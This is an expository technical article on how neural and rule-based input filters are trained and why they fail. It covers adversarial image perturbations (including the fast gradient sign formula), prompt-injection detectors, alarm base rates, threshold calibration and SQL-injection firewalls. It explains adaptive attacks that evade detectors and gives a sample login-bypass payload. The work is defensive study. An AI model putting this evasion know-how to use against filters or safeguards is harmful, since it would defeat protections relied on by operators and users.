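# Neural-network input filters against attacks: how they are trained, and why they fail on adversarially perturbed images

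## What an input filter does and what it has to recognise

An input filter is a learned model that handles an input before another model, called the protected model, labels the image or answers the question. When the inputs are database queries, the filter does the same job for a database instead of a model. Much of the appeal of a filter is that an operator can add, retrain or replace it without changing the protected model.

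A filter is either a detector or a purifier. A detector gives each input x a score D(x), rejects the input if the score is above a threshold, and otherwise passes it through unchanged. A purifier rewrites every input to remove whatever an attacker may have added, so the protected model f receives a cleaned version g(x) and returns f(g(x)). A detector fails when it accepts an attack or rejects a harmless input. A purifier never rejects an input, so its failures show up only as wrong answers from the protected model, either because the attack survived the rewriting or because the rewriting destroyed something the model needed.

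*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models can break published defences, places most defences for image classifiers in one of three groups: detectors, purifiers, and classifiers trained to label attacked images correctly. The third approach, adversarial training, changes the protected model itself and so involves no filter. Bunzel (2026) calls it the most widely studied and benchmarked family of defences in *VanillaBench*, which makes it the natural standard of comparison for filters.

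### Adversarial examples

Researchers call these hostile inputs adversarial examples, a term with a broad and a narrow sense. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, apply it to any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, follow the narrower usage of image research, where an adversarial example is an image x′ that is close to a natural image x with label l but receives a different label. The attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance and untargeted if any wrong label will do. The difference between the images, δ = x′ − x, is the adversarial perturbation.

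The standard example of an adversarially perturbed image is a photograph of a panda that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) to attack GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into classes. According to Zhang and Li's survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%, while people could not tell the two pictures apart.

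The attack needs very little computation. A network's training uses a cost J(θ, x, y), which measures how wrong the network with parameters θ is about an image x whose correct label is y. Training adjusts θ to lower the cost. The attacker leaves θ alone and asks, for each value in the image, whether raising it or lowering it would increase the cost. The gradient of J with respect to x answers this for all the values at once. The attacker then moves every value by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

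x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. In the GoogLeNet demonstration, ε was 0.007, corresponding to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. The resulting pattern depends on the network's parameters, and *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that people find no meaningful structure in it even under magnification. A person could not write a rule for spotting it, but that does not settle whether a second network can learn one.

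### How much the attacker may change

Two measures of distance are commonly used to define "close to x". The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, √(Σ δᵢ²). The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest distance allowed to the attacker.

The most common budget for small images is 8/255 in L-infinity. Colour values in a digital image run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each value up or down by at most eight steps. CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values per image. Changing every value by the full eight steps gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, on a scale where the brightest value is 1. The usual L2 budget for these pictures is 0.5, which is far too small for that change but would let the attacker move one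 value halfway across its range, much more than the eight steps allowed under the L-infinity budget. A result under one budget therefore does not establish the same result under the other.

These figures are widely used largely because of a public leaderboard, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which set budgets of 8/255 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet's larger photographs. It took these values from earlier work that aimed to leave an image's true label unchanged, so that any change in the model's answer would be the model's error.

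The leaderboard ranks models by robust accuracy, the share of images that a model labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute this exactly for networks of practical size, so evaluators run an attack and count the images on which it fails. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack could succeed on some of those images. A weak attack will therefore make any defence look more robust than it is.

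*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) shows how little perturbation an undefended model can withstand. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 95.09% of clean images correctly. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 57.86% at a perturbation budget of 1/255, 8.94% at 2/255, 0.14% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255. Adversarial training at 8/255 raised accuracy at that budget to 43.10% but lowered accuracy on clean images to 84.07%. The most robust CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel found on the leaderboard uses larger networks and reaches 75.28% at the same budget and 93.6% on clean images. A filter in front of an undefended classifier has to provide all of that protection itself.

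The budget is a convention, and researchers have criticised it for different reasons. Gilmer and colleagues observe that shifting an image sideways by one pixel hardly changes it for a viewer, yet for most images it is a large change by any of these measures. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that, at 8/255, the leaderboard's standard attack alters CIFAR-10 images so strongly that even simple detectors flag nearly all of them, whereas other attacks with similar success are much harder to detect. A filter's high detection rate against one well-known attack may therefore reflect how strongly that attack alters images.

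### What the attacker knows

The same detector can look excellent or useless depending on what the attacker knows about it. Carlini and Wagner test detectors against three attackers.

- The zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a filter exists and computes the perturbation against the protected model alone. This is a filter-unaware attack.
- The limited-knowledge attacker knows what type of detector is in place and how its makers trained it, but has neither its parameters nor its exact training data.
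- The perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters as well.

An attacker who has the parameters can search for an image that the protected model mislabels and that the detector scores below its threshold. An attack computed against both models is called an adaptive attack. The limited-knowledge attacker must instead train a substitute detector on similar data and attack that, hoping the result also works on the real one. It often does because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an image computed to fool one network frequently fools another with a different design and training data.

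Testing can start with filter-unaware attacks, because a detector that misses them has already failed and doesn't need to be tested against stronger attackers. A detector that withstands a well-designed attack from the perfect-knowledge attacker will also withstand the other two attackers. Success against filter-unaware attacks alone proves little. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten of the detection methods they examined once their attacks targeted the detector as well as the classifier.

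Keeping a filter secret makes attacks harder, which can be worth having, but it doesn't ensure that the filter will still work once the secret is out. Real attackers may seldom have a company's model parameters, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, considers black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only send inputs and read the answers, the most practical. But NIST also reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and that attacks computed on a substitute model transfer to the target. Because past defences have passed weak tests and then fallen to stronger attacks, NIST recommends evaluating defences against strong adaptive attacks.

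### Attacks with a required content, and attacks with only an effect

What a filter can learn depends mainly on what the attacker must leave in the input. In SQL injection, for example, the attacker exploits SQL, the language programs use to send requests to databases. A careless website pastes whatever a visitor types into such a request, so an attacker can type a fragment of SQL where the site expects a name, and the database executes it as a command. The attacker can rearrange, pad or encode the fragment, but the attack fails unless the fragment is still working SQL when it reaches the database.

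Gilmer and colleagues describe a family of cases in which the attacker can build the input from scratch, but the input must carry a payload. Malware, for example, has to run and do its damage, and spam has to deliver its advertisement. A detector can look for that payload. The constraint also makes attack methods from image research harder to apply. NIST cites two studies of network traffic and phishing data in which attacks designed for continuous inputs, such as pixels, produced examples that could not exist in practice.

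An adversarial perturbation is any δ within the budget that makes the protected model err on x + δ. It has no payload and need not contain a shape, a texture or a code fragment. Which perturbations succeed depends on the model, so retraining it changes the set, though transfer shows that the old and new sets usually overlap.

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish two cases for a detector that learns from samples. If the attacker's procedure does not use the defender's models, its outputs follow a fixed distribution, and the defender can collect examples and train on them. If the procedure takes the parameters of those models as an input, no fixed distribution exists. Each time the defender retrains the filter, the attacker can rerun the computation against the new version and produce perturbations unlike those in the training set. Spammers and malware authors also adapt to filters, but their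 adaptations are limited because the advertisement has to remain readable and the program has to run.

That limit can be quite loose. Malware authors write viruses that encrypt their payload and vary the decryption routine from copy to copy, so two programs that do the same thing may look very different. The limit is looser still for prompt injection, which is text placed in material that a language model reads, to redirect the model from its user's task. The text has to convey an instruction, but it can use any wording that the model follows. Attacks vary in how tightly they are limited, with SQL injection near the strict end of the range and the pixel perturbation at the loose end.

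Gilmer and colleagues doubt that pixel perturbations deserve so much attention as a security problem. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need a change that nobody could notice, and found no convincing example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, for instance, can knock the sign over. NIST reports that researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation. This is a fair criticism of the budget as a picture of real attackers, but a filter that fails against someone confined to eight steps per colour value will also fail against someone with the same knowledge and more freedom.

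### Counting alarms

A detector's true-positive rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. The chance that a particular alarm is real depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of inputs that are attacks.

Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has a true-positive rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector flags 99 of the attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so just under 1% of its 10,098 alarms are real. For even half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to drop to about one in 10,000.

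The odds that an alarm is real equal the odds of an attack before the alarm, multiplied by the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate. Here that ratio is 99 and the odds before the alarm are 1 to 9,999, so the odds that an alarm is real are 1 to 101. Raising the true-positive rate from 99% to 100% would barely change these odds, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would increase them tenfold.

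Security researchers have known this since at least 2000, when Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* described a hypothetical small computer installation that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of which belong to intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be real. With a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) still listed the base-rate fallacy among the field's common pitfalls.

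Recent detectors for language models can also raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests prompt-injection detectors. For one of them, 89.3% of alarms are real when a tenth of the inputs are attacks, but only 7.0% are real when one input in a thousand is an attack. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it scores a random attack above a random non-attack 87.9% of the time. When 2% of cases were attacks, it gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

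Summary scores like AUROC can be misleading because they average over all possible thresholds, including many that no operator would choose. In *PIDS-Bench*, two detectors have nearly equal AUROCs of 0.9985 and 0.9979, out of a maximum of 1. When the comparison covers only false-positive rates below 10%, the first scores 0.850 and the second 0.937. Evaluators therefore now often fix the false-positive rate, commonly at 1%, and report the true-positive rate at the matching threshold. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) argues for this practice because harmless prompts dominate real traffic, where even a modest false-positive rate can make a safeguard unusable. As the million requests show, even 1% may be too high when attacks are rare.

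*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) sets the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on the same harmless inputs it uses for evaluation. It acknowledges that this favours the detectors, since an operator must choose the threshold before the traffic arrives. An operator can still estimate the false-positive rate from a sample of ordinary traffic. The true-positive rate can't be estimated this way, because it depends on which attacks the evaluator tried, and an attacker who knows the threshold can search for inputs that score just below it.

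## How a detector is trained

A detector is a binary classifier, and its makers follow much the same steps whether the inputs are prompts, web requests or pictures. They collect attacks and harmless inputs, turn each one into numbers, fit a model that gives the attacks higher scores, choose a threshold, and test it on kinds of attack that they left out of training. Most of these steps are routine, but problems usually come from the training examples, because the model will learn any difference between the two groups that lowers its training loss, including ones unrelated to why an attack works.

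### Collecting and representing the examples

Public datasets often contain mislabeled attacks. *Enhanced Web Payload Classification Using WAMM* (Osama, Elebiary and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to check all 525,195 web requests that one such dataset lists as harmless. The model classified 48,522 of them (9.2%) as attacks. Specialists in web penetration testing then reviewed more than 300 samples from across the dataset and agreed with the model on every one. A detector trained on the original labels would have learned to let those attacks through.

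Other researchers write the examples themselves. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, generated 5,441 prompts, most of which combine a task, such as summarising, with a short document and one inserted instruction. The label depends on what the instruction asks for. Harmless and hostile instructions both appear inside the document and after it, so that position is a poor clue to the label. To check this, Akhi tested a rule that uses only position, and it got 54.4% of the labels right, barely better than guessing.

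The detector then needs a numerical representation of each input. Akhi uses DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained language model that turns a text into a vector. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) instead uses the values that the protected language model computes internally as it processes the prompt. For database queries, *ModSec-AdvLearn* (Floris, Scano and colleagues, 2023) uses a row of zeros and ones recording which of 62 hand-written rules the query matches.

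This choice limits what any later training can achieve. Akhi's detector cuts off each input after 256 tokens, or word pieces, so it cannot react to an instruction placed after that point. If an attack and a harmless query match the same rules, no classifier working from those rules can separate them.

### Fitting the classifier

For each input x the model computes a number z(x), called the logit, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

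D(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z(x)))

Let y be 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless input. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise the cross-entropy loss over the N examples:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ yᵢ log D(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − D(xᵢ)) ]

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for each example. An attack with a score of 0.9 adds 0.105 to the sum, while an attack with a score of 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes contribute the most to it. The derivative of an example's loss with respect to its logit is D(x) − y, so the examples that the model gets most wrong have the most influence on each training step. Akhi's detector has two outputs instead of one, which is mathematically equivalent. Its training consists of two passes over the training prompts in batches of 16.

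With enough data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when D(x) equals the share of attacks among training examples that look like x. The score therefore depends on how common attacks are in the training set. Attacks make up 48% of Akhi's training set, where a score of 0.5 would mean roughly even odds of an attack. Attacks are far rarer in live traffic, so an input with the same score would probably be harmless there, and an operator needs some other way to choose a threshold.

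### Setting the threshold

Operators usually set a detector's threshold by scoring a calibration set, which consists of harmless inputs not used in training. If the set has 1,000 inputs and the operator will accept a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest calibration score, and the detector flags any input that scores above it.

If a new harmless input comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places when ranked with the 1,000 calibration scores. The detector flags the input only if its score is among the ten highest, which has a probability of 10/1,001, just under 1%. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) gives the general form of this rule. The detector counts the calibration scores at least as high as the new one, adds one, and divides by n + 1, where n is the number of calibration scores.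 It flags the input if the result is no larger than the target rate α. The rule limits false alarms for any scoring model, even a useless one, but does not guarantee that the detector will catch attacks.

The 1% is also an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. For one particular set, according to *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021), the true false-positive rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. Here that is Beta(10, 991), so the true rate will lie between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets and exceed the 1% target for about 46%.

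An operator who wants more assurance can pick a higher calibration score as the threshold. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) derives the risk from the binomial distribution. If m of the n calibration scores lie above the threshold, the chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds α is the chance of at most m successes in n trials with success probability α. Choosing the fifth-highest score out of 1,000 leaves four above it and cuts the risk from 46% to about 3%. The expected false-positive rate falls to 0.5%, but the detector will miss some attacks it would catch at the lower threshold.

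### When live traffic differs from the calibration set

A detector's calibrated false-positive rate may not hold if the harmless inputs change. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set the thresholds of three published prompt-injection detectors so that each flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one collection, then tested the detectors on other prompts with the same thresholds. ProtectAI-v2, a widely used detector, flagged 39.7% of harmless emails and tables, and 46.0% of harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. The smaller version of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 flagged only 2.7% and 13.0%, respectively, but it was also the weakest at catching attacks, missing 84% of them even in the collection used for calibration.

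A change in traffic can also leave the threshold too high. Biswas prompted a general language model to judge whether each input contained an injection, and used the probability of a "yes" as the score. In a test on instructions hidden in documents, it flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents but missed 80.5% of one class of attack. Its AUROC was 0.909, so a lower threshold could have caught many of the missed attacks. ProtectAI-v2 had an AUROC of 0.42 on the same task, which is worse than chance and which no threshold would fix.

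Live traffic contains attacks, which complicates the obvious remedy of recalibrating on recent traffic. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that outliers left in a calibration set typically make the test too cautious, so that it detects fewer outliers later. For example, at the error rate that Osama and colleagues found, 1,000 supposedly harmless requests would include about 92 attacks. Even if a detector scored every attack above every harmless request, a threshold set at the tenth-highest score would have only nine of those attacks above it, so the detector would miss about nine in ten similar attacks.

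### Learning the source instead of the attack

Researchers often take their attacks from one set of sources and their harmless inputs from another, so a detector can do well by recognising an input's source. Fomin assembled 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, many of which contain only attacks or only harmless prompts. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time.

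Ordinary testing hides the problem because the test prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts. Fomin's detector had an AUROC of 0.996 in such a test. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn, training on the others and testing on the one left out, the AUROC fell to 0.912. It is less clear how much of the drop comes from the detector recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Deleting 14 features that Fomin had identified as shortcuts hardly changed the result, apparently because other features carried the same information. None of seven standard remedies closed the gap.

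Matched pairs test for this fault more directly. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each web page containing an injection with a copy of the same page without it, so topic, layout and source are identical within a pair. A detector that relies on those alone must give both pages the same score, so it gets exactly one of them wrong and its accuracy is 50%. The BrowseSafe-Guard detectors are also trained on such pairs, with an added term in the cross-entropy loss that rewards a gap between the two scores.

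### Learning the traces of one attack tool

Even with matched pairs, the injected text may have telltale features unrelated to its purpose. If one program or one set of templates produced all the attacks, the detector can learn to recognize patterns specific to that source. A good way to check for this is to leave whole families of attack out of training and test the detector on them.

Akhi's experiment shows how much a detector's measured accuracy can depend on the test set. The detector classified every prompt correctly in a random tenth of the data held back from training, but 70.1% of those prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. Akhi then tested on a set dominated by three kinds of attack absent from training: instructions in an encoding such as base64, instructions split into pieces for the model to reassemble, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to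 75.5%, while flagging every input would have scored 66.0%. In a repeat of the experiment, the detector caught every attack of the kinds it was trained on and 88.1% of the split instructions, but only 18.2% of the encoded ones.

More data of the same kind did not help. A detector trained on a quarter of the prompts did about as well as one trained on all of them. But adding just 24 encoded and split attacks to the training data raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test of those two kinds of attack and harmless prompts.

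Akhi then wrote new prompts in encodings that the detector had never seen, half with a hostile instruction and half with a harmless one. The 24 training examples had raised detection of hostile prompts from 23.3% to 96.0%, but had also cut the share of harmless prompts that the detector let through from 92.0% to 9.3%. The training set contained no harmless encoded prompts, so the detector had learned to treat any encoding as an attack. A test with only new attacks would have missed this problem. The natural fix is to include harmless encoded prompts in training.

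Attacks also change over time, so a split by date is a useful third test. Chen and colleagues recorded when each injection appeared on a live website, and found that the number of distinct combinations of attack type, placement and goal grew from 481 at the end of 2025 to 614 by September 2026. Regular retraining can help. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) studies ten months of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules. Its detector was trained on human labels for the first month and on its own labels after that, and it matched a detector trained on human labels throughout. The paper also adds a separate monitor for unfamiliar attacks, which a detector trained on its own labels could easily keep mislabelling.

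### Adversarial training

So far the attacks in the training set have been fixed, while a real attacker can change an attack until the detector accepts it. Adversarial training, which the previous section described as a way to harden the protected model, can be applied to the filter as well. Write A(x) for the set of altered versions of x that the attacker could use, and ℓ for the cross-entropy loss on a single example. The defender then solves a min-max problem:

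min over θ of Σᵢ max over x′ ∈ A(xᵢ) of ℓ(D_θ(x′), yᵢ)

The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the version of an attack that the current detector gets most wrong. The outer minimum is the defender's choice of parameters that do best against those versions. Harmless inputs usually stay as they are, so for them A(x) contains only x. In practice the defender alternates between the two problems:

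1. For each attack in a sample from the training set, search A(x) for a version with as low a score as possible.
2. Add that version to the training set with the label "attack".
3. Refit the detector on the enlarged set.
4. Repeat the search against the new detector.

Repeating the loop matters because refitting the detector changes which versions of an attack score lowest. Floris and colleagues go through the loop only once for ModSec-AdvLearn, their detector for database queries, and they acknowledge that new attacks computed against the refitted detector can still succeed.

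The method also assumes that the defender can specify A(x) in advance. The set must include the changes that real attackers make, every member must still work as an attack, and the search must find a member close to the worst one. For pixel perturbations, the set is easy to define as every x + δ with max |δᵢ| ≤ ε. For a database query, it might contain every rewriting that preserves what the query does, but nobody can list all the ways to phrase an instruction to a language model.

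Floris and colleagues compare two choices of the set. In one, the attacker may switch any λ of the rule matches on or off. For a detector that adds up a weight wⱼ for each matching rule, these changes can move the score by at most λ · max |wⱼ|, so the defender can skip the search and penalise the largest weight during training. But many of those combinations could never come from a real query, and preparing for them may reduce accuracy.

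Floris and colleagues also retrained the detector on attacks rewritten by WAF-A-MoLE, a program that repeatedly alters a query to lower a detector's score. These are real, working attacks, but they too contain traces of the tool that made them. Some of the program's changes trigger rules by accident, and the retrained detector gave more weight to those rules. Floris and colleagues generated their test attacks with the same program, so part of the measured improvement may not carry over to an attacker who uses a different one.

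### Training on harmless inputs only

Anomaly detection avoids the need for attack examples. The defender trains a model on harmless inputs and flags whatever does not resemble them. A common choice is an autoencoder, a network in which an encoder e compresses the input into a shorter vector and a decoder d tries to rebuild the input from it. Training minimises the reconstruction error on harmless inputs:

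r(x) = ‖x − d(e(x))‖²

The error r(x) serves as the detector's score, with a threshold set on held-out harmless inputs as before. (Passing the rebuilt input on to the protected model would turn the same network into a purifier.) The method relies on the network rebuilding unfamiliar inputs badly because it has learned to compress only harmless ones. The training objective doesn't guarantee this, since it is computed only on harmless inputs.

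A detector's accuracy depends heavily on how its input is represented. *Adaptive Dual-Layer Web Application Firewall (ADL-WAF) Leveraging Machine Learning* (Sameh and Selim, 2025) describes earlier work with two autoencoders trained on normal web requests. The one given requests as character codes had an accuracy of 0.71, and the one given word vectors had 0.94. Accuracy combines missed attacks with false alarms, so even the higher figure does not show how many harmless requests the detector would block.

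The two approaches tend to miss different attacks. A classifier trained on labelled attacks can miss kinds that were absent from its training set, as Akhi's did with encoded instructions. An anomaly detector has some chance of catching a new kind of attack, but it will miss one that looks ordinary in the chosen representation, and it will flag harmless but rare inputs. Small perturbations are hard for it to detect because the altered image stays so close to an ordinary one. Anomaly detection also needs careful labelling. If a tenth of the "harmless" training inputs are attacks, the autoencoder learns to rebuild those as well.

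Sameh and Selim try to deal with rare harmless inputs by using two detectors in sequence. The first looks for unusual requests, and the second decides whether an unusual request is an attack or something like a stray "&" in a name field. Both learn from labelled examples, although Sameh and Selim call the first one anomaly detection. The system blocks a request only when both detectors flag it, which reduces false alarms but lets an attack through if either detector misses it. Blocking a request when either detector flags it would catch more attacks, but the false-positive rate could be as high as the sum of the two detectors' rates.

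## Filters for database queries and tables

Database queries and table rows are structured, so most random changes make them invalid. An attacker has to alter the input while keeping it valid, which should make filtering easier than it is with images. In SQL injection, the query must also keep its harmful function, which gives the filter something else to detect, but a falsified table row often only has to be plausible.

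### SQL injection and rule-based firewalls

A login form shows how SQL injection works. The website pastes the name and password that a visitor types into a query such as:

`SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '(name)' AND password = '(password)'`

The database returns a row only if both the name and the password match. Suppose the visitor types `admin' -- ` as the name. The quotation mark ends the name early and the two hyphens start a comment, so the database ignores the rest of the line, including the password check. It returns the administrator's row, and the website logs the visitor in.

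A website can prevent this by never treating typed text as part of the query. Since many sites don't do this consistently, operators often add a web application firewall, which inspects each request before the site handles it. Many firewalls rely on the OWASP Core Rule Set, a free collection of patterns written by security experts. The open-source firewall ModSecurity uses it, as do commercial products from Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare. Version 4.0.0 has 319 rules, 62 of which target SQL injection.

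Each rule has a severity, from 2 for a notice to 5 for a critical match. The firewall adds up the severities of all the rules that a request matches:

s(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ xⱼ

Here xⱼ is 1 if the request matches rule j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the rule's severity. The firewall blocks the request if the sum exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 4, it blocks a request that has one critical match, or a warning (3) and a notice together. Operators can choose among four "paranoia levels", each of which adds rules to the level below.

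A rule's severity reflects how much damage an attack could do, not how well the rule separates attacks from ordinary traffic. Scano, Floris and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this mismatch in *ModSec-Learn*. At a false-positive rate of 1%, ModSecurity caught 92.5% of attacks with the 20 rules of the lowest level, but only 68.6% with all 60 rules they counted. The added rules match more harmless requests, so the threshold has to rise to keep false alarms at 1%, and more attacks then score below it.

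Their remedy keeps the rules but trains a classifier on labelled examples to learn how much weight each rule match should get. With all the rules on, logistic regression caught 99.35% of attacks at the same false-positive rate. Training can give a useless rule a weight of zero, as it did for 18 of the 60, or a negative weight to a rule whose matches are more typical of harmless requests.

### Learned weights under attack

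These figures are for attacks that were not adapted to the firewall. In ModSec-AdvLearn (first posted in 2023, revised in 2025), Floris and colleagues added an attacker who does adapt. They tested three kinds of model, none of which is a neural network. Support vector machines (SVMs) and logistic regression compute a weighted sum, as the original firewall does, and random forests combine many decision trees.

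They used two datasets. The ModSec-Learn dataset has 25,000 harmless requests from real web traffic and 25,000 attacks from public collections and a testing tool. The WAF-A-MoLE dataset has 345,199 harmless queries generated from a restricted SQL grammar and 393,629 attacks from security testing tools. In both, the attacks and the harmless examples come from different sources, so a classifier could partly learn to tell the sources apart. However, a list of rule matches contains much less information about the source than the full text would.

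The attacks rewrite a query without changing what it does. The WAF-A-MoLE program tries random changes and keeps those that lower the firewall's score, using up to 2,000 requests to the firewall. Floris and colleagues ran it separately against each classifier, which makes this an adaptive attack. The search is fairly simple, and a better one might get more queries through. But the program is given the firewall's exact score, while a real attacker may learn only whether the firewall blocked the request.

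The table gives true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 1%, with all 62 rules available. "Retrained" means the training data included rewritten attacks. The plain SVM is the version that favours using few rules.

| Classifier | ModSec-Learn data, no attack | ModSec-Learn data, under attack | WAF-A-MoLE data, no attack | WAF-A-MoLE data, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard firewall | 75.7% | 30.9% | 61.0% | 39.1% |
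| SVM | 99.4% | 69.9% | 86.8% | 64.0% |
| SVM, retrained | 99.3% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 82.6% |
| Random forest | 99.6% | 87.5% | 87.0% | 64.3% |
| Random forest, retrained | 99.7% | 95.1% | 87.2% | 84.9% |
| SVM with capped weights | 99.5% | 98.3% | 82.6% | 58.7% |
| SVM with capped weights, retrained | 99.7% | 98.4% | 84.2% | 81.8% |

On the ModSec-Learn dataset, rewriting the attacks cut the standard firewall's detection rate by more than half, while the retrained random forest lost less than five percentage points. The plain SVM, which learned its weights without preparing for rewrites, caught nearly every unmodified attack but missed three in ten of the rewritten ones.

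The retrained classifiers did worse on the WAF-A-MoLE dataset, where they caught about 80 to 85% of rewritten attacks. The best result came from the retrained random forest, which caught 84.9%, while the standard firewall at its best setting caught 45.9%. Floris and colleagues describe this as an 85% improvement, which is relative to the firewall's detection rate.

The retrained random forest caught only 87.2% of the attacks in their original form, so rewriting the attacks accounts for little of what it still misses. The harmless examples in this dataset are also SQL queries, so patterns that look for SQL probably match many of them too. Retraining cannot fix that problem, which would take better rules or a different representation of the query.

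### Why retraining helps

An attacker can change the 62 rule matches only by editing the query. To stop a rule from matching, the attacker has to find another wording that does the same thing in the database, and that wording often matches a different rule.

For the SVM, Floris and colleagues compared how often each rule matched queries before and after rewriting. More than a third of the rules matched less often afterwards. Others were unaffected, and some matched only the rewritten queries. The original SVM had put most of its positive weight on rules that rewriting could evade, and retraining shifted weight towards the other rules.

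The extra weight on rules that match only rewritten queries may not help against a program other than WAF-A-MoLE. The shift towards unaffected rules is more reassuring, although another program might use rewrites that evade those too. The retrained SVM also kept negative weights on some rules that rewriting can affect, so an attacker can still lower the score.

A more general protection is the penalty on the largest weight that the previous section mentioned, for an attacker who can switch any λ of the rule matches on or off. To see why it works, let δⱼ be −1 if rule j stops matching, +1 if it starts matching, and 0 if nothing changes. Then Σ|δⱼ|, the L1 size of the change, is at most λ. The score changes by Σ wⱼδⱼ, and this has a simple limit:

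|Σ wⱼδⱼ| ≤ Σ |wⱼ||δⱼ| ≤ max|wⱼ| · Σ |δⱼ| ≤ λ · max|wⱼ|

The first step assumes that all the changes push the score in the same direction. The second replaces every weight with the largest absolute weight, and the third applies the attacker's limit. The largest absolute weight is the L-infinity size of the weights, so limiting the L1 size of the change pairs with limiting the L-infinity size of the weights. Mathematicians call these two measures dual.

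Suppose two firewalls both give an attack a score of 10. In the first, the score comes from two rules with a weight of 5 each, and in the second, it comes from ten rules with a weight of 1 each. An attacker who evades two rules lowers the first score to 0 but the second only to 8.

Floris and colleagues limit every weight to between −t and t for some chosen t, which is equivalent to adding the penalty λ · max|wⱼ| to the SVM's loss.

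On the ModSec-Learn dataset, the SVM with this cap caught 98.3% of rewritten attacks without having seen any in training. It spread its weight over 56 rules, while the plain SVM used 35. On the WAF-A-MoLE dataset, however, the capped SVM caught 58.7%, fewer than the plain one, probably because a single rewrite can change many rule matches at once, and λ · max|wⱼ| is a useful limit only if λ is small. Retraining the capped SVM on real rewrites raised its detection rate to 81.8%.

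In an image, the attacker may alter every pixel value by up to ε, without this limit on the number of changes. A weighted-sum score can therefore move by up to ε · Σ|wⱼ|, which generally grows with the number of values.

### Neural detectors for SQL injection

Neural detectors take the query text as input, so they can use patterns that no rule describes. Their reported accuracy is very high, but most of their robustness tests are much weaker than ModSec-AdvLearn's.

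*Enhancing Web Application Firewalls with BERT-GNN for SQL Injection Detection* (Musoke, Badii and Ashlam, 2026) uses a language model to turn each word piece of a query into a vector. A second network combines the vectors of neighbouring pieces and classifies the whole query. It classified 99.67% of held-out queries correctly, with 10 false alarms and 21 missed attacks.

The robustness test measured how much the predicted probability of an attack changed when about 10% of the pieces were removed at random from 99 attacks. The average change was only 0.0037. But random deletions are not attempts to evade the detector, and they may leave a query that no longer works. For one of the 99 attacks, removing an important piece changed the probability by 0.307. An attacker would look for such weak points, which an average over random changes mostly hides.

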